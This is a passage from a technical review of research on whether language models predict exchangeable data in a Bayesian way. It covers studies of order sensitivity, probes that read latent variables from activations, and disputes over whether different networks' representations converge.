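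Exchangeability implies a property that is easier to test. Given the same past observations, the agent must make the same prediction for the next observation as for any later one. For example, if the agent has seen that 35 of the first 50 patients had a fever, it must assign the same probability of fever to the 51st patient and the 75th. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) call this the *martingale property* in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

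The martingale property is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient. For example, we can change the Pólya urn so that the first draw adds one ball and the second adds two. The expected proportion of red balls still doesn't change, so the martingale property holds. But the draws are no longer exchangeable, because red-red-black has probability 1/15 and black-red-red has probability 1/10.

Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, which have all since been replaced by newer models. In one experiment, they gave a model 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had it continue the list many times. They checked whether its average predictions stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Over continuations of 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more of them left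 it. With normally distributed numbers instead of tosses, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. That is correct if "Bayesian" means exactly exchangeable, but the long continuations are a harsh test because, as Falck and colleagues point out, rare lapses add up. A model that goes wrong on 1% of steps will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and in 63% of 100-step ones.

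*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the drift can be temporary in newer models. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single response. In their example with Llama, the average probabilities of the answers shifted over roughly the first five repetitions and then settled. Starting the list with a few of the model's answers from separate conversations reduced the drift and also affected accuracy. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, 50% when the researchers averaged its repeated answers, and 78% again when the list began with five answers from separate conversations. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

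### Where the sensitivity to order comes from

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks in which each position in the text can draw on information from other positions. Most transformers receive a signal that marks each position, because otherwise they would have trouble distinguishing "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This signal is unwanted for exchangeable data, because reordering the data doesn't change their probability.

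Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences of paired numbers. In each sequence, one number in every pair was the same linear function of the other, plus noise, so the function's coefficients were the latent. A transformer with 0.2 million parameters and no position signals predicted long sequences much better than a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters. It did well even when trained only on sequences of eight pairs.

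They also recovered the model's distribution over the latent without looking inside the network. They let the model continue a sequence for 200 steps, estimated the coefficients from the continuation, and repeated this 100 times. For an exchangeable model, the spread of these estimates approximates its uncertainty about the latent, since the latent is a function of the infinite sequence. With one coefficient, the KL divergence between the estimated and correct distributions was 10.7 after training on sequences of two pairs, 0.083 after eight pairs and 0.023 after 128. This is an early result on synthetic data, from a network designed to have the symmetry. It shows that de Finetti's construction can work in a transformer, but doesn't show that commercial language models use it.

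Later work measured how much sensitivity to order raises the loss of ordinary models. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's average loss on randomly ordered data into two parts. The first is the loss that remains after averaging the model's predictions over all orderings. The second is the extra loss from using a single ordering, which is zero for an exchangeable model.

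After 256 yes-or-no observations, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were 0.020 bits per observation worse than a Bayesian's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's were 0.011 worse. The researchers mixed in 1% uniform guessing to prevent infinite losses. Results varied more between models in a more realistic task, where the models answered questions from several pieces of evidence in arbitrary order. Averaging over orderings reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by about 0.15 bits per token, but Llama 3.1 8B's by only 0.014.

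The position signals were largely responsible for the sensitivity to order. When Chlon and colleagues changed them to mark every example as starting at the same position, the variance in Qwen's predictions across orderings fell by a factor of about 21. In small transformers trained without position signals, reordering had no effect beyond rounding error. But the signals also carry useful information. In a task where the first example mattered more than the rest, the same change raised the loss from 0.18 to 0.95 bits.

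Some models learn when to ignore order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to predict people's choices, shuffling the earlier trials into 50 random orders. Reordering hardly changed the predictions for an experiment in which people picked the odd object out of three, where the order of trials carried no information. It did change the predictions for an experiment in which each offer of money now or later depended on the person's previous answer. By contrast, *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a language model standing in for an unknown function could reach different conclusions when the same evidence came in a different order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, always ended in the same state regardless of order.

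### Calculating with a latent that the prompt supplies

Writing out its reasoning before it answers also makes a large difference to a language model's accuracy. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), the prompt described eight invented classes of protein, gave the exact probability of every measurement for each class, and listed the results so far. Models that answered immediately gave badly wrong probabilities for the classes. The three newer models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families, were nearly exact when they reasoned first. Larger models seem to do better even without written reasoning. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.906 between consistency with Bayes' rule and the logarithm of a model's size, although every model it tested changed its probabilities too little.

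These results tell us more about the models' calculations than about their concepts, because the prompt included the protein classes and the models did not have to posit a latent variable themselves. Filbry and colleagues also did not test exchangeability.

The other experiment by Filbry and colleagues bears more directly on the theorems, which assume that an agent has one joint distribution. They asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating passing different thresholds. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers usually violated the laws of probability in more than half of the cases. Within a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. It may therefore be a mistake to treat a network as one agent across all its conversations, since Bob's distribution could depend on which conversation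 he is having.

### Reading a latent from a network's activations

Even a perfectly exchangeable predictor might not represent its latent variable in an accessible form. Researchers check whether a network does by fitting a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal activations.

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for the topics of documents using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a simpler relative of the hierarchical Dirichlet process. Both models ignore word order and treat each document's latent as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. Real text is not exchangeable, but its topic depends much less on word order than its grammar does.

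They first trained a small transformer on 10,000 artificial documents generated from five topics. From its activations, a linear probe identified a document's main topic 83% of the time, compared with 87% for LDA itself. They then turned to models trained on natural text, using the topic mixtures that LDA inferred as the target:

| Network | 20 topics, online posts | 20 topics, Wikipedia | 100 topics, Wikipedia |
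|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-2 Large | 62.4% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| GPT-2 before any training | 27.3% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

The last row shows why a probe needs a control. An untrained network's activations still depend on the document's words, which reveal a good deal about its topic. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the fair comparison is therefore between the trained network's 87% and the untrained network's 58%, not the 5% expected from random guessing.

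A good probe is weak evidence of which latent a network uses. In the table, the same activations supported good probes for both 20 and 100 topics, so these results do not establish that the network divides documents into either number of topics. Zhang and colleagues say that the network's own topic breakdown is unlikely to match the LDA model they chose.

A follow-up, *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024), argues that a network's activations should contain a *predictive sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that is as good for prediction as the entire past. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. The summary determines what the agent should believe about the latent, but it is not the latent itself.

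Linear probes recovered such summaries from three-layer transformers trained on artificial data. When the inputs were normally distributed numbers, probes of the activations after the tenth number recovered the mean and spread of all ten. They recovered the tenth number almost perfectly but the earlier nine only roughly, so the network had not simply stored the list. In another test, the network received random points from one of 784 possible rectangles. After 50 points, a probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time when the possible sides were evenly spaced, and 88.5% of the time when they were not.

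A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but the network may not use it. Chlon and colleagues first found that a linear probe could recover the count of ones and the length of the list almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether Qwen uses the count, they ran it on two lists with different counts and copied a small part of its activations from the first run into the second, a method called *activation patching*. At one layer, this moved the prediction 88% of the way towards the prediction for the first list. Copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect. Qwen therefore appears to use something close to the count, at least for coin tosses.

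In terms of the natural latent theorem, a probe tests one direction of equivalence, whether Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. The theorem predicts that the probe will succeed when Alice's latent is redundant. For example, either half of a long document is usually enough to estimate its topics, so any latent of Bob's that makes the halves independent must nearly determine those topics. But the complete text also determines them, and the text is not a concept. The probe results are interesting because a linear function is enough, which the theorem does not guarantee.

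### Whether different networks converge

Researchers can also compare networks with each other, without choosing a human latent as the target. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge towards a shared statistical model of the world. They reported growing similarity even between image models and text models.

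Much of the debate since then has been about measurement. A common score, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), measures how closely the similarities between pairs of inputs in one network match those in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated networks can still score well above 0. If the activations of two networks were independent random numbers, linear CKA would be about d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d the number of units in each network. For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 with 100 units, 0.5 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 4,000, so larger networks would seem to converge even if they had nothing in common.

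Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling one network's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, then measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Two networks still often agreed on which inputs were nearest to a given one, but they agreed less on how far away those neighbours were.

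The correction is now also in dispute. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a good match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for this maximum can itself remove the growth in CKA with model size, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that local and global measures differ in what they compare, not just in scale, so disagreements between them are hard to interpret.

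Even with a perfect correction, CKA would not test whether two networks have equivalent latents. Suppose one network represents 100 independent quantities with equal variance, and another represents 99 of them in the same way but omits the last. Their linear CKA is 0.995, even though the missing quantity could be the one that people care about. If the second network instead represents all 100 quantities but stores one of them on a scale 100 times larger, each representation is a function of the other, yet their linear CKA is only 0.10.

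### What the convergence is evidence of

Papers differ widely on the evidence for convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it overwhelming, even between networks and the human brain, but sees no consensus on what the representations converge to. The much more sceptical *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that training made representations less alike in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with average similarity (CKA) falling from 0.864 to 0.612. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The paper attributes this similarity to shared architecture and shared data statistics, not to a common model of reality.

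Shared data is a plausible explanation because people wrote most of the text, took most of the photographs and chose what to record. Two networks could both have a category for dogs because dogs form a natural cluster, or because both learned from people who use the word "dog". Comparisons with brains do not easily separate these explanations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if scale and training push models towards a representation that brains share, they should also make models more similar to brains. But a model that learned more from human writing could resemble human brains for that reason alone.

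The source of the agreement may not matter much for communication between people and today's AI, but it matters a great deal for systems that learn mainly from their own experiments or from instruments, because agreement that came from human writing might not extend to them. Comparing networks whose training data had little human selection in common would be more informative.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection. It accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, but rejects the inference from this to a single underlying reality. It argues that similarity alone does not determine what a representation is about, and that a stronger hypothesis might have to include how a network uses the representation in a task.

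The mathematical results give no general reason to expect networks to converge on the same representations. Nielsen and colleagues showed that models can make nearly identical predictions with very different representations, and the guarantees for identifiable exchangeable mechanisms require data that vary between environments in particular ways. Where networks really do agree, the explanation must therefore come from the data, the architecture or the training method.

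### Testing mediation and redundancy in a network

None of these studies measured both mediation and redundancy for a latent inside a trained network, and there still seems to be no direct test. The patching experiment comes closest to testing mediation. If the count of ones accounted for everything the network had learned from the list, copying the count would have moved the prediction all the way, but the prediction moved only 88% of the way. The experiment also involved a single prediction rather than two large bodies of data, and it did not test whether each half of the list determined the copied activations.

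Redundancy is the easier condition to confirm. If the candidate latent has finitely many values, a probe's average log loss on fresh data cannot be lower than the uncertainty that the data leave about the latent. So the latent is redundant if one probe can predict it accurately from the first half of the data and another can predict it accurately from the second half.

Mediation is harder, because its error is a difference between two entropies:

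I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = H(X₂ | Λ) − H(X₂ | Λ, X₁).

Researchers can train one predictor of X₂ that uses only Λ and another that also uses X₁. Each predictor's loss is an upper bound on the corresponding conditional entropy of X₂, but the difference between the losses doesn't bound the difference between the entropies. If adding X₁ doesn't improve prediction, Λ may mediate, or the second predictor may have missed a dependence. Such dependences are common in text. The halves of a novel share characters, plot and style as well as topic, so a topic mixture could easily pass the redundancy test and still be far from a mediator.

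Wentworth has warned against applying natural latents directly to language models. One difficulty is clear from the theorem itself, which does not specify what to use as the observables. If X₁ and X₂ are two halves of a document, their natural latent describes that document, including its spelling conventions and its author's habits, whereas a person's concept of a dog comes largely from dogs. If X₁ and X₂ are instead the activations of two layers, a latent could look redundant just because the network had carried it forward. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers receive, so information from an early layer tends to persist.
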